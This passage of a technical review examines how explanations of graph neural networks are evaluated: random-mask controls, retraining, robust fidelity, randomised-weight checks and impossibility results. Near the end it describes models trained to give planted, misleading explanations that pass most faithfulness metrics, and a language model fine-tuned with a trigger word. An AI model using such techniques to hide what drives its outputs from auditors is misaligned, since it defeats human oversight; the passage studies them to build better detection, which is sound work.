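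These results reverse those of an ordinary fidelity test in the same paper, which keeps only the explanation and checks whether the model's output stays the same. GradCAM and Occlusion did best in that test on four of the six datasets. The unnatural graphs may explain the reversal, but so may the change from testing whether an explanation is sufficient to testing whether it is necessary. Random came first in the fidelity test on BA-2Motifs, but the comparison was uneven because the paper scored the reference rankings on their full masks and cut the explainers' masks to ten edges. The random mask therefore probably left a graph much closer to the original.

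The explainers had little room to differ on the real datasets. On MUTAG, the fine-tuned model still had an accuracy of 85% with a random half of the edges removed, compared with 91% at the start. On MNISTbin, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point even with most edges removed, so the ranking of the explainers on that dataset means little.

### Why random removal matches the true explanation

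Removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the true explanation on every dataset with a known explanation except Benzene. Amara, El-Assady and Ying give two reasons. Informative edges depend on one another, so losing a few of them can be as bad as losing them all. Informative edges may also be correlated with edges outside the explanation, so deleting those outside edges does damage too.

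The first reason is easy to check for BA-2Motifs. A graph with a cycle has about 25 edges, five of them in the cycle. Removing 30% means deleting about eight edges, and a random set of eight includes at least one cycle edge with probability

1 − C(20, 8) / C(25, 8) ≈ 0.88

If one missing edge is enough to hide the cycle, random removal succeeds almost as often as removing the cycle itself. Removing only 10% of the edges at random, or about three, succeeds with probability 0.50, so a smaller fraction would better distinguish random removal from removal of the cycle.

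BA-HouseGrid has more redundancy, because each graph contains between two and five motifs. With three houses in a graph, the chance that at least one stays intact is about 90% after 10% of the edges are removed at random, and 60% after 20%. This fits the paper's finding that accuracy starts to fall after 10% when the true edges are removed first, but only after 20% when edges are removed in random order.

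The tie on MUTAG probably occurs because the fine-tuned model can recover the label from the rest of the molecule, so removing the true explanation does little damage either. Broken motifs cannot explain the tie, because a MUTAG molecule has about 30 bonds and three random deletions hit at least one of a nitro group's three bonds only 28% of the time.

Benzene may be the exception because its edges include the bond type. If a mask leaves a few ring bonds, their type could still reveal the ring, so the mask would have to remove the whole ring to hide it. The paper does not test this.

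These ties greatly reduce the test's power. If the true explanation does no better than random removal, no explainer can be expected to do better either, even with more graphs. The normalised score described earlier also becomes unstable. An explainer that ties with Random on such a dataset could be anywhere from perfect to worthless. Losing clearly to Random is still evidence against an explainer, unless the pattern of deletions leaks the label.

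### A second study and the same tie

Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, trained new models on graphs that kept either only the most important edges or only the least important. They compared GradCAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX with random scores on five datasets, using two types of network (GCN and GIN).

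They tested every new model on the original, complete graphs. This brings back a mismatch, because the models were trained on fragments. Low accuracy could therefore have many causes, so they draw conclusions only from high accuracy. It shows that the most important edges are informative if the model was trained on those, or that the explainer missed something if the model was trained on the least important edges.

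The paper also reports that nodes left without any edges can distort the result, because their features remain visible. When few edges were left, accuracy was 65% on one dataset and 85% on another with these nodes kept, but fell to 17% and 65% with them removed. The paper assigns the 17% to MUTAG, which has two classes, but 17% is the chance rate for the six classes of the ENZYME dataset, so the names are probably swapped.

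GNNExplainer performed much like random scores in most settings. Rezaei and colleagues count this as a failure, whereas *GInX-Eval* counts GNNExplainer among the better methods because it matched both Random and Truth. The findings are compatible, since the two papers differ mainly in how they interpret a tie with random. Such a tie means little unless the true explanation does better than random.

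The other explainers' performance varied with the setting. PGExplainer did well on BA-2Motifs with a GCN, but it missed one of the two motifs with a GIN. On a version of the dataset with a third motif, it was no better than random. The ranking of some explainers also depended on the share of edges kept. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that retraining cannot serve as a general benchmark, and recommend it only for a specified network, dataset and number of edges.

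### What a retrained model can show

Retraining replaces the model under study. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the test therefore indicates whether an explainer finds the dataset's key features more than it indicates what a particular model does. Suppose a model identifies mutagenic molecules by their nitro groups, and these molecules usually also contain an amino group. An explanation that highlights the nitro groups is correct, because deleting them changes the model's predictions. But a model retrained without the nitro groups can use the amino groups instead and lose no accuracy, which makes the explanation look worthless.

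Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment on artificial data. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the features in the worst order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but when they did, it stayed level until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

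The formula used to generate the data suggests another reading, because it also gave the features a shared noise term roughly ten times as large as the signal. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. If the fitted model did this, it depended on those 12 features, and the early fall in accuracy reflected that dependence. Refitting would then have hidden the dependence by letting the new model cancel the noise in another way.

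A counterfactual explanation concerns one trained model, so retraining is best used as a supplementary test. Retraining is also slow. *GInX-Eval* needs ten rounds of fine-tuning for each ranking, and one round on MNISTbin takes nearly five minutes for the slower of its two networks. With 15 rankings and five random seeds, that dataset alone would take about 60 hours on one processor.

### Scores that leave the model alone

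Robust fidelity makes the altered graphs less unnatural by deleting fewer edges. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) delete each edge of the explanation with a small probability α, record how far the model's confidence falls, and average over many draws. They used α = 0.1 and 50 draws. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary fidelity.

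To test the score, they damaged true explanations by known amounts. A good score should fall steadily as the damage increases, which gives a rank correlation of −1 between the two.

| Dataset | GCN: ordinary | GCN: robust | GIN: ordinary | GIN: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
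| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust fidelity ranked the explanations almost perfectly in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both scores ranked them in exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this dataset. It is also possible that the model does not rely on the grid, in which case the "true" explanation is the wrong standard.

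Partial deletion works badly when evidence is redundant. In dinitrobenzene, the earlier example with two nitro groups, a correct explanation contains one bond from each group, and both must be deleted. With α = 0.1, only 1% of draws delete both bonds, so there is a 61% chance that none of 50 draws does. The explanation would then score zero, the same as most random pairs.

*F-Fidelity* combines partial deletion with a single round of fine-tuning on randomly masked inputs, and never removes more of an input than was removed during fine-tuning. All explainers share the same fine-tuned model, so no explainer's masks can leak labels into the training. Zheng and colleagues tested it on images, time series and text. A possible weakness is that fine-tuning brings random masks into the model's training distribution, while an explainer's masks may be more concentrated and so remain somewhat outside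 it.

Another approach leaves the explanation in place and perturbs the rest of the graph. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly add and delete edges outside the explanation and average the model's predictions. The explanation scores well if this average stays close to the original prediction. Their full method, OAR, gives less weight to unnatural graphs. It judges naturalness by the reconstruction error of a second network, which is trained on graphs from the dataset and makes larger errors on unusual ones. A simpler version, SimOAR, omits this network and limits the number of changes.

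Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers by how much of the true explanation each recovered, then checked how well each evaluation method reproduced that ranking. Their agreement score is in effect the share of explainer pairs placed in the same order, so guessing would average 0.5. Across four datasets, ordinary removal scored 0.33 to 0.73, OAR 0.93 to 1.00, and SimOAR 0.80 to 0.93.

This method tests whether the explanation is sufficient, whereas a counterfactual explanation is supposed to be necessary. But the measure of naturalness would also be useful for random controls. An experimenter could measure how natural the graph is after the explanation is removed, and keep only random masks that leave a similarly natural graph. If removing the explanation still has the larger effect, the difference is less likely to be caused by an unnatural graph.

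### The replacement value

Removing a feature usually means replacing it with another value, such as zero or an average. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 explainers on an image classifier and found that the explainers' ranking changed with the replacement value. They prove that this can happen even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature x by a weight w and sums the results. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by w·x, while adding random noise changes it in proportion to w alone. Suppose one feature has w = 2 and x = 1, and another has w = 1 and x = 3. The second matters more when features are set to zero, and the first matters more when noise is added.

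Picard and colleagues also found that, among the existing replacement values they tested, those that removed information most effectively produced the strangest images. Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity to the neutral input among the known failures of attribution methods, and advise authors to report the one they used or to average over several.

On graphs, the corresponding choice is between deleting an edge and setting its weight to zero. In *GInX-Eval*'s fidelity test, this choice changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell by up to tens of percentage points when edges were deleted, but usually by a few points or less when their weights were set to zero. In the paper's GIN model, a message is the neighbour's vector plus a term calculated from the edge weight, so an edge with zero weight still delivers the neighbour's vector. A random control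 that set weights to zero would be just as ineffective, so a tie between it and an explainer would be uninformative.

### Recent standings against random

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, July 2026) is a large benchmark that tests eight explainers on ten tasks, which involve classifying nodes or edges or predicting numbers for them. Its main score, Pertinence, compares each explainer's order of deletion with between 30 and 100 random orders; the benchmark does not include a random explainer. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the model's output further than a random order has, so 0.5 is meant to represent chance. The table gives the scores for edges.

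| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
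| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

GNNExplainer is again close to random. GraphMask appears to be worse than random, but Pertinence counts ties as losses, as Nerini and colleagues point out. If 38% of the steps were ties, a random explainer would score (1 − 0.38)/2 = 0.31, the same as GraphMask's lowest result. A smaller bias raises the score, because the comparison stops at the step where the explainer changes the prediction, and that step favors the explainer. Scoring a random explainer would have shown the actual chance level. Counting each tie as half a win would remove the larger bias.

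Integrated Gradients easily beats random in this benchmark, but it lost to random in *GInX-Eval* and in Hooker and colleagues' image tests. Those tests retrain the model, and this benchmark does not. The method may find edges that the trained model uses but a retrained model can do without, or its deletions may leave especially unnatural graphs. Comparing it with random masks that leave equally natural graphs would help decide between these explanations.

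Nerini and colleagues leave counterfactual explainers for future work. The broadest recent comparison of counterfactual explainers with random edits is still the one by De Sanctis and colleagues, which covers 18 datasets but does not control for how natural the edited graphs are.

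## What beating random masks shows about the model's dependencies

Suppose an explainer's masks beat matched random masks on hundreds of graphs, even when both leave equally natural graphs behind. A reader might conclude that the explainer has found what the model uses and why. That conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
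| Deleting these parts changes the score more than deleting typical parts of the same kind | Matched random masks |
| The explainer chose them because of what this model learned | The same explainer on randomised models |
| The model uses no other parts for this prediction | Deletions and additions outside the explanation |
| The stated reason for their importance is right | Edits that separate rival reasons, and models with a known mechanism |

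*ICE* (2026) compares the words that an explainer selects from a text with 50 random sets of words. This tests only whether the selected words matter more than random ones, which can be true even if the other three claims are false.

### An explainer that never queries the model

Without seeing any model, a chemist could write an explainer that always selects the nitrogen–oxygen bonds. In the earlier molecule with 60 bonds and one nitro group, deleting those bonds always changes the prediction of the model that detects nitro groups, while deleting a random pair changes it just under 10% of the time. If a different model relies on an amino group, the explainer still selects the nitrogen–oxygen bonds, but deleting them doesn't change that model's prediction.

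The success on the nitro model is real, because the experimenter ran that model on the masked graph. Comparison with random masks tests the explainer's mask, regardless of how the explainer produced it. But people often use explainers to find out whether a model has learned something unexpected, and this rule can't tell them. The explainer trained on TF-IDF text differences has the same weakness.

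Checking that explanations are stable doesn't help. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that an explainer returning the same random scores for every input and every model satisfies three of the paper's four conditions for reliability.

### A real effect with the wrong reason

A mask can change a prediction by exploiting a quirk of the model, as an adversarial attack does. Suppose the nitro model also labels any graph with an isolated atom as non-mutagenic, because its training data contained no such graphs. A molecule has 100 bonds, one nitro group and one chlorine atom. An explainer deletes the chlorine's bond, which isolates the atom and changes the prediction. If only the three nitro bonds also have this effect when deleted, the explanation's p-value is 4/100 = 0.04.

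Replacing the chlorine with another atom, while keeping the bond, would leave the prediction unchanged, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model uses chlorine as a sign of mutagenicity. This replacement tests whether the prediction depends on the chlorine itself or only on the bond, whereas more random deletions would only confirm that the bond matters.

A reader can also misinterpret a dependency that doesn't come from unnatural graphs. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, for example, a model could use a feature with no information about the label to subtract noise from the informative features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such a feature a suppressor and lists counterfactual explanations among the methods that give suppressors credit. The model does use the feature, so the credit is correct, but a reader would be wrong to infer that the feature is itself associated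 with the class.

### Redundant routes

Now suppose the molecule with 60 bonds has two nitro groups, as dinitrobenzene does. An explanation that selects the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in one group identifies something the model uses, but deleting those bonds never changes the prediction because the other group is intact. A random pair of deletions breaks both groups 0.5% of the time. An explanation can therefore do worse than random masks without being false.

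One way to reveal the dependency is to break the other nitro group first and repeat the comparison. Deleting the explanation's two bonds then always changes the prediction, while deleting a random pair from the remaining 58 bonds changes it 10% of the time. In practice, it is hard to know which other part to break.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that the smallest sufficient explanation can score zero for faithfulness, defined as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, because it may not be at all necessary. To score well, an explanation has to include all the possible causes of the prediction. In an example from *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), RC-Explainer selected both nitro groups in a molecule, while each of the other explainers found at most one. RC-Explainer adds one edge at a time and scores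 each by what it contributes beyond the edges already chosen.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) uses a tiny network to show that redundancy lets several explanations fit equally well. The network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. Its output is 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node alone leaves every output correct, so the explanations "A", "B" and "A and B" all fit perfectly. Choosing the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between "A" and "B", because the two nodes are interchangeable.

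Setting a node to a value it would not normally take shows which explanation is correct. If X is 0 and the experimenter forces A to 1, the network's output becomes 1, but the explanation "B" predicts 0. Only "A and B" predicts the output correctly for every such intervention on either node. For molecules, a similar test would add a nitro group to a molecule that has none, which would reveal each route separately.

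The paper calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination, and distinguishes it from underspecification, where the data are too limited to choose between explanations. It mainly recommends using more varied interventions to address overdetermination, and permitting a narrower set of explanations to address underspecification. If several explanations still fit, it recommends reporting them all. Which interventions would separate the routes in a large network is still an open problem.

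### Randomising the model

The randomised-weight test introduced earlier checks whether an explainer responds to what a model has learned. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises the weights in stages, from the output towards the input. Explanations should become less like the originals as more layers change.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) gives an example of a clear pass. Randomising the part of an image classifier that represents each class reduced its accuracy on bird photographs from 92.0% to 1.5%. The rank correlation between the explanations before and after randomisation was zero.

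*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) describes passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The results in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* illustrate this. The table shows the rank correlation between explanations of trained and untrained models, where lower is better, and the share of predictions that stayed the same when the model received only the top 10% of edges.

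| Explainer | Mutagenicity: correlation | Predictions kept | REDDIT-MULTI-5K: correlation | Predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.124 | 0.607 | 0.040 | 0.125 |
| SA (gradient) | 0.221 | 0.568 | 0.183 | 0.158 |
| RC-Explainer | 0.248 | 0.986 | 0.465 | 0.472 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 0.608 | 0.537 | 0.158 |
| PGExplainer | 0.278 | 0.674 | 0.123 | 0.175 |
| CXPlain | 0.327 | 0.868 | 0.696 | 0.279 |
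| PGM-Explainer | 0.597 | 0.603 | 0.829 | 0.300 |

On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, a set of discussion networks, GNNExplainer does best on the randomisation test and worst at preserving predictions. PGM-Explainer does worst on the randomisation test and second best at preserving predictions.

GNNExplainer's low correlations may not show that it responds to the model. The paper averages absolute correlations, so two unrelated rankings would score about 0.15 for a Mutagenicity graph with 31 edges and 0.03 for a REDDIT graph with 595. GNNExplainer is close to both values, as pure noise would be. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns that noisy explanations can do well on this test for that reason. GNNExplainer usually starts from random edge weights, so an experimenter should also run it twice on the trained model. If those two explanations are just as different, the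 low correlations are not evidence that it is sensitive to the model.

A high correlation can also be misleading. *Shortcomings* points out that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a good explanation should keep some of its original form. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.272 for an explainer that is itself a trained network, and notes that this explainer keeps its learned weights when the detector's are randomised. The paper therefore advises comparing results only within one family of explainers. Retraining the explainer on the randomised detector would show how much of the similarity comes from the explainer's earlier training.

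### The test in the Dead Salmons paper

The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares how well explanations fit, not how similar they are. The experimenter runs the whole method on the trained network and scores the explanation's fit, then does the same for many randomised networks. The test uses the earlier p-value formula with randomised networks in place of random masks, so the number of randomised networks limits how small p can be.

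The paper lists several ways to build these null models:

| Null model | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| All weights randomised | The architecture |
| One block of layers randomised | Everything learned in the other blocks |
| Internal vectors rotated at random | Distances between vectors, but not their directions |
| Partly trained network | What the model learned early in training |
| Labels shuffled | The model and the inputs, but not the link between inputs and labels |

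The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property from a network's internal values. Probes at every layer of BERT, an early language model, were much better than random guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For predicting parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes at the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies.

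The results for geography were more favourable. The paper probed a small language model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The word vectors that enter the model already explained about 45% of the variation. After passing through layers with random weights, they explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that, so training had added something. Comparing the trained layers only with random guessing would have credited them with information that was already in the input.

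### Combining random masks with randomised models

An experimenter can vary the mask and the model in one experiment. Suppose an explainer makes a mask for a trained graph network, and the experimenter tests it against matched random masks on that network and on a randomised copy. These invented figures are falls in the probability of the original prediction:

| | Explainer's mask | Average random mask | Difference |
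|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Randomised model | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The mask has three times the effect of a random one in both the trained and the randomised model, so its advantage may not reflect anything learned. The absolute advantage is 0.38 larger in the trained model, but the randomised model's output hardly changes whatever one deletes. The mask might consist of edges next to the target, which tend to matter in any message-passing network.

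Percentiles among matched random masks solve the problem of scale. It also helps to make a second mask by running the explainer on the randomised model, and to test each mask on both models. The next table gives invented mean percentiles for an explainer and for the distance rule, where 0.5 is chance:

| Mask made for | Explainer: trained model | Explainer: randomised model | Distance rule: trained model | Distance rule: randomised model |
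|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Randomised model | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The explainer's masks average 0.88 on the model they were made for and 0.54 on the other, a difference of 0.34. The difference is zero for the distance rule because it produces the same mask for both models. Comparing the two methods with random masks on the trained model alone would not distinguish them, since both score 0.90.

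An untrained network also responds to some edges more than others, and the explainer found those edges in the randomised model, so its 0.86 there is not a failure. However, the result means that a high percentile is no evidence that the model learned anything useful.

A real experiment needs several randomised models, because a single one may be unusual. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the forecasts of a graph-based weather model, uses both deletion tests and randomised weights, and compares the results of both with reference controls.

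### What attribution scores cannot reveal

All these tests run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, studied how much a user can infer from attribution scores alone. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its average output for the neutral inputs.
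- **Linear:** the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores, so if a model adds up one term per feature, each feature gets the credit for its own term.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from a neutral input to the real one, has both properties. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, has them too. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, using the scores to infer how a model behaves may be no better than random guessing. Any rule that answers a yes-or-no question from the scores will, for some models, answer "yes" at least as often when the correct answer is no as when it is yes.

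For example, two models might each have a single feature whose neutral value is 0 and actual value is 1. In the first model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1. In the second, it rises from 0 to 1.5, then falls back to 1 as the feature reaches its actual value. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, but lowering the feature slightly from its actual value would lower the first model's output and raise the second's.

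Edges are either present or absent, but a similar ambiguity arises with two of them:

| How the model uses two edges | Output with both | With one | With neither | SHAP score of each edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Deleting one edge lowers the output by 0, 0.5 or 1. The SHAP scores don't show which, but running the model three times with edges deleted would.

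The theorem does not show that these methods fail on every model. In a linear model, the scores do show how each feature affects the output, and gradients can still describe the effect of very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that one can answer a clearly defined question directly by running the model repeatedly. Testing a mask by deletion is a direct query of this kind, so the theorem is no objection to it.

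*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a version checked in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from model to model unless it leaves the pair unranked. This matters when researchers compare explanations across training runs, but they can still test which feature a particular model uses.

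### Graph models trained to mislead

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies self-explaining graph networks, in which an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph. Although the classifier receives only the subgraph, the explanation may not contain what the model used, because the extractor receives the entire graph and can compute the answer itself, then encode it in the subgraph it selects.

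In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether a graph has more red or more blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier only has to recognise the colour of the selected node. The model is always right, and its explanations never include a red or blue node.

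An explanation can beat random masks without containing the nodes that determined the model's answer. Suppose a graph has 12 red, 8 blue, one green and one violet node, and the explanation is the green node. Without the green node, the classifier receives no signal it can use and gives each class a probability of 0.5. Deleting any of the other 21 nodes changes nothing, because red keeps its majority. The green node therefore has the largest effect, with p = 1/22 ≈ 0.045. The model needs the green node to pass on its answer, but the red majority determined that answer.

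Azzolin and colleagues planted such explanations by choosing irrelevant nodes for each class and training the models both to classify correctly and to select those nodes. They attacked three architectures (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) on four datasets: the coloured graphs, handwritten digits, molecules (MUTAG) and sentences labelled by sentiment. The explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score of at least 92% in 11 of 12 cases and 59% in the other. Accuracy was at most about two percentage points below that of normally trained models, and sometimes higher.

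Azzolin and colleagues then checked how many of these false explanations were rejected by existing faithfulness metrics, allowing 50 altered graphs per explanation. An ideal metric would reject 100%. The ranges cover the three architectures.

| Test | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
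| Delete random edges outside it | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Replace the rest with part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| EST (their new metric) | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The result of removing explanations from molecules is the most relevant to counterfactuals. This test rejects an explanation only if the prediction stays the same after removal, so a rejection rate of 4–5% means that removal changed about 95% of the predictions. These explanations were false by design, yet a counterfactual explainer that produced them would have a validity of about 95%, which would look excellent. Azzolin and colleagues did not compare the explanations with matched random masks, so it is unclear how much of that 95% is above chance.

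The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) keeps the explanation, removes different combinations of the other nodes and edges, and records the largest change in the output. If any of these masks changes the prediction, the explanation omitted something the model uses. On the coloured graphs, deleting enough red nodes would expose the deception, but deleting edges alone never would.

A larger search raised EST's rejection rate from about 50% to about 65%. The metric can still reject a good explanation because an altered graph is unnatural, and it can't detect irrelevant parts that an explanation includes alongside the relevant ones. After normal training on the sentences, GSAT passed every time by selecting the whole graph.

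The attack requires control over training, but misleading explanations can also arise without an attack. Azzolin and colleagues trained models normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. On the digits dataset, SMGNN was 87% accurate, but its explanations highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of them. GSAT's explanations on the same dataset picked out the digit, and EST rejected only 2.4% of them.

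### Models with planted dependencies

Random masks can't show whether an explanation identifies the right mechanism, because researchers seldom know a trained model's mechanism. One solution is to build a model with a known mechanism. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small neural networks, each paired with artificial data, whose weights are set by hand to produce one specific behaviour, such as "output true if any input is true". Setting the weights by hand avoids a weakness of benchmarks like BA-Shapes, where a trained model may not use the motif that the benchmark treats as the correct answer.

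The table shows the mean squared error between the scores from six attribution methods and the correct scores. In the "conflict" network, some inputs cancel the effect of others.

| Method | Conflict | All inputs needed (AND) | Any input enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.175 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
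| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are exact for AND and OR but not for conflicts. Lee and colleagues suggest that when one input cancels another, the gradient inside the network falls to zero, so neither input gets any credit. Shapley value sampling tries many combinations of inputs, which can reveal the conflict.

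Known mechanisms also help to locate faults. In a test with irrelevant inputs, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, though in theory it should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the popular software library Captum applied in the wrong place. Correcting it reduced the error to zero. A comparison with random masks might have shown that DeepLIFT performed badly, but not whether the method, the model or the code was responsible.

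Lee and colleagues also planted a dependency in two versions of a language model by fine-tuning them to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared. They then measured how much credit each method gave the trigger. In the version that responded more reliably, removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.04. In the other version, no method scored above 0.08, perhaps partly because the dependency was weakly planted. Experimenters should therefore first check that the model responds to the trigger.

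Even when the mechanism is known, the correct scores depend on the convention used to derive them. Lee and colleagues replaced inputs with a neutral value, usually zero, and a different value could change how much credit each input gets. Success on a small handmade network also doesn't guarantee success on a large trained one.

*XAI-Units* covers tables, images and text, but the same approach would work for graphs. An experimenter could build one network that detects nitro groups, a second that accepts either a nitro or an amino group, and a third that detects nitro groups in a dataset where an amino group always accompanies them. The second would test whether an explainer reports that either group is enough. The third would test whether the explainer reflects the model or the data, because the amino group would predict the label perfectly but have no effect on the network's output.
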